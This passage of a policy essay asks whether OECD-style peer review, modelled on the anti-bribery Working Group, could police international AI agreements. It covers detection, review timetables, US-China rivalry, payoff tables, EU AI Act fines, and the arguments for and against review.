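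One advantage for reviewers would be that training the most advanced models takes a great deal of computing power, which Ho and colleagues think may make large projects easier to track. But reviewers could know that a data centre is training a model without knowing whether anyone tested the model properly. Similarly, reviewers of bribery laws could easily read a statute but struggled to tell whether prosecutors were trying to use it.

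Enforcement of older security treaties has depended heavily on people outside the official monitoring system to expose violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five arrangements for controlling technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors revealed the programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The Working Group likewise got some of its best evidence about BAE from campaigners and an English court. For AI, the most useful witnesses would be engineers, but in many countries an engineer who revealed a secret government project would risk prison.

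The Working Group's timetable is much too slow for AI. It gives a country two years to report on the Group's recommendations, and Brazil's last two full reviews were nine years apart. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a model that cost $100 million to train at the time of a review would cost $10 million by the follow-up and about $3,000 nine years after the review. A rule that originally covered only the most expensive projects would by then miss thousands of equally capable ones.

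Peer reviews can be faster. The Working Group demanded quarterly reports from Britain in 2008, and an AI review could focus on a few urgent questions. Technical rules could also go in an annex that experts update without a new treaty. But a government needs time to change a law or hire inspectors, and a developer can release several models in that time.

Reviewers of AI would have to examine safeguards before an accident, whereas the Working Group could learn a good deal from cases that had already gone wrong. Even ten years after a bribe, a court can fine the company that paid it and confiscate its profits, and the buying country can hold a new tender. But no one can reliably recall a powerful model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a critical report two years later would not undo the harm.

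### Two leading rivals

Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. An agreement between so few states might be easier to negotiate than the OECD's, which needed ten large exporters. Each state could also direct its retaliation at the one that broke the agreement, which Brewster doubted was possible over bribery. If China caught the United States breaking a limit on AI, it could stop observing the limit too.

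But peer review works badly when the only two reviewers are each other's main rival. The Working Group can adopt a report over the objection of the country concerned because more than 40 other members can still agree on it. If the United States and China were the only members, each would write the report on the other, and each would dismiss the report on itself as propaganda. Adding other countries would make the reports more credible, though many of them buy their AI from one of the two and might be careful not to offend it.

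The United States belongs to the OECD and the G7, and China belongs to neither. China's absence weakens the bribery treaty in some markets, but it could make an AI treaty collapse, because an American president would be unlikely to slow American developers while their main competitor went ahead.

The greatest difference may be that governments themselves compete over AI. Companies pay the bribes that win a power station contract, even if their governments collect tax on the profits. But armies and intelligence services want to use the most capable AI models, and may pay for their development. Reviewers would then be asking officials about their own government's secret projects. Military secrets would be even harder to share than companies' proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verification under the Biological Weapons Convention,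 and that one reason was that such information might be exposed.

The BAE case suggests that a government would defend itself by citing national security. Governments can plausibly make that argument about bribery only in unusual cases, such as a threat from a major ally, but they could make it about almost any decision to let an AI developer continue.

### A gain of 10 in place of 1

In the game between two exporters, a government gained 1 by shirking, so the expected loss from exposure, *pc*, had to exceed 1 to deter it. The payoffs below, also invented, raise that gain to 10. Each government still gets 3 if both restrain their AI developers and 2 if neither does.

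| | B restrains | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −8, 13 |
| **A shirks** | 13, −8 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains its developers, A gets 13 by shirking and 3 by complying. If B shirks, A gets 2 by shirking too and −8 by complying, because it falls far behind. A gains 10 by shirking in either case, so review alone deters A only if *pc* exceeds 10.

| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Exposure must cost more than, if shirking gains 1 | If shirking gains 10 |
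|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50 |

Better detection alone can't close this gap. Even if reviewers caught every breach, exposure would have to reduce a government's payoff by more than 10 to deter it, and 10 is over three times its payoff when both comply. The American order of 2025 on foreign bribery was an entirely public breach, and exposure seems to have done the administration almost no harm.

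In the original game, foreign penalties raised the total deterrent to 1.1, which was enough to outweigh the gain. Against a gain of 10, that total falls short by 8.9. If review still contributed 0.5 and the chance of a foreign penalty stayed at 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 47.5 to outweigh the gain. If the chance rose to 0.9, the penalty would still have to exceed about 10.6.

Retaliation changes the calculation more. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and B stops restraining its developers as soon as it discovers that A has cheated. A gains 10 for each year of undetected cheating, and then loses 1 a year because both get 2 instead of 3. If B discovers the cheating after two years, A has gained 20, and it takes 20 years of lost co-operation to cancel that gain. If B discovers it after one month, A has gained only about 0.8, which ten months of lost co-operation would cancel.

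On these assumptions, quick detection matters more than harsh criticism, and a review every few years would deter very little. But the calculation also depends on A's advantage disappearing once B resumes the race. If a month's head start gave A a permanent lead, even quick detection would come too late.

### Whether the EU could replace American prosecutors

American prosecutors gave the Convention much of its force by punishing foreign companies whose home governments had not punished them. The EU is the most obvious candidate to do this for AI. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, covers providers outside the EU if their systems affect people inside it. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

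The maximum European fine for an AI company with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion, several times the largest FCPA penalty up to 2016, which was $800 million. American law reached Siemens because its shares traded in New York, and European law similarly reaches AI companies because they want European customers. Since developing a separate model for one market is expensive, some companies may follow the European rules everywhere.

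Other companies might keep their best models out of Europe. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can't act against the government projects that rivals would fear most. It is unclear how far the Commission's powers would extend to a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Commission can fine a company but, unlike American prosecutors, cannot seek prison sentences.

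The EU would also have a weaker claim to legitimacy. When the United States punished Siemens, Germany had already agreed in a treaty that foreign bribery was a crime. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to the duties in the AI Act. Because most of the largest AI developers are foreign, Washington could easily call European fines disguised protectionism, as French politicians once complained about the FCPA. It has already cited weak anti-corruption enforcement as one reason for tariffs on Brazil, so it might well retaliate against European fines in the same way.

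Even if the EU enforced its law vigorously, other governments might not follow. Acorn and Allen found little firm evidence that American bribery cases had prompted other countries to bring their own. European fines could make companies more careful with products they sell in Europe, but the fines are much less likely to persuade an American or Chinese government to restrain its developers.

### The case for review

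Peer review helps most where governments give up little by following a rule. A government that reports serious AI accidents to others suffers some embarrassment but keeps its lead. If it could gain only 0.3 by hiding them, a *pc* of 0.5 would be enough to make it report. Similarly, the Working Group on bribery was much better at getting laws passed than at getting them used. The World Internet Conference found a gap in incident reporting in most of the 24 countries it assessed, and both the Paris Call and Guterres support filling it.

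Shared facts could also reduce the gain from shirking. Suppose a government values a lead at 10 but learns that racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster it would count as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, so the net gain falls to 5. If the added risk is 10 points, the net gain is zero. The similar argument that bribery damages the exporter's own economy had little effect on governments, but a catastrophic accident would be harder to ignore.

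This mechanism needs evidence that each side believes, and governments are unlikely to believe a rival's accusation. They might more readily believe the UN's scientific panel because it includes experts from many countries. In July the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Peer review could add details about how each government had responded.

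Peer reviews might also help officials who already want stricter safeguards. Delegates to the Working Group told Jongen that they used its reports in arguments with reluctant ministries. Many governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and their staff could use an international report in the same way. These officials would be most effective where the law already protected their decisions, as it did when Canada's attorney general refused to help SNC-Lavalin.

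The Convention's history also suggests how a non-binding process could prepare for a binding one. By the time ministers wanted a treaty on bribery, officials had spent years agreeing on what the crime was, and negotiators finished the text in six months. If officials agreed now on what counts as a serious AI incident or an adequate test, governments could act quickly after an accident or a change of leadership.

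Governments negotiating an AI treaty could also copy Article 15, which prevented the Convention from binding early ratifiers until enough large exporters had joined them. An AI treaty might come into force only when countries with, say, 80 per cent of the world's advanced computing capacity had ratified it. If the United States and China each had more than 20 per cent, it could not bind either until both had ratified. But Britain ratified the Convention in 1998 and did not pass the Bribery Act until 2010, so the condition should also require working inspections.

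### The case against it

Critics can reply that a weak review is worse than none if governments rely on it. The Biological Weapons Convention let states believe that others had given up such weapons while the Soviet Union was making them. A government could satisfy AI reviewers with a new law, a testing institute and a well-written report while hiding its most dangerous project. Its rivals would then either be deceived, or suspect deception and race anyway.

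Stronger inspections would reduce this risk, but they too depend on political relations. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty the following February. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency continued to find that Iran was complying. The agency can report a violation but must leave any punishment to the Security Council and individual states. The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves over AI.

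Peer review could also favour whichever state takes it least seriously. An open government with a free press and independent courts would reveal more of its failures than a secretive one, so it might look worse. If it tightened its rules in response, it could lose ground to a rival whose failures stayed hidden.

These objections are very strong against using peer review to enforce a limit on how far or how fast states develop AI. They are much weaker against reviews of accident reporting or the security of model weights, because a government gains little by cheating on those and often wants the protection for itself. Its rivals also benefit if it keeps a dangerous model from being stolen. But a government may present its good record in these areas as proof that it is also limiting its AI development, and reviewers without access to its military projects could not contradict it.
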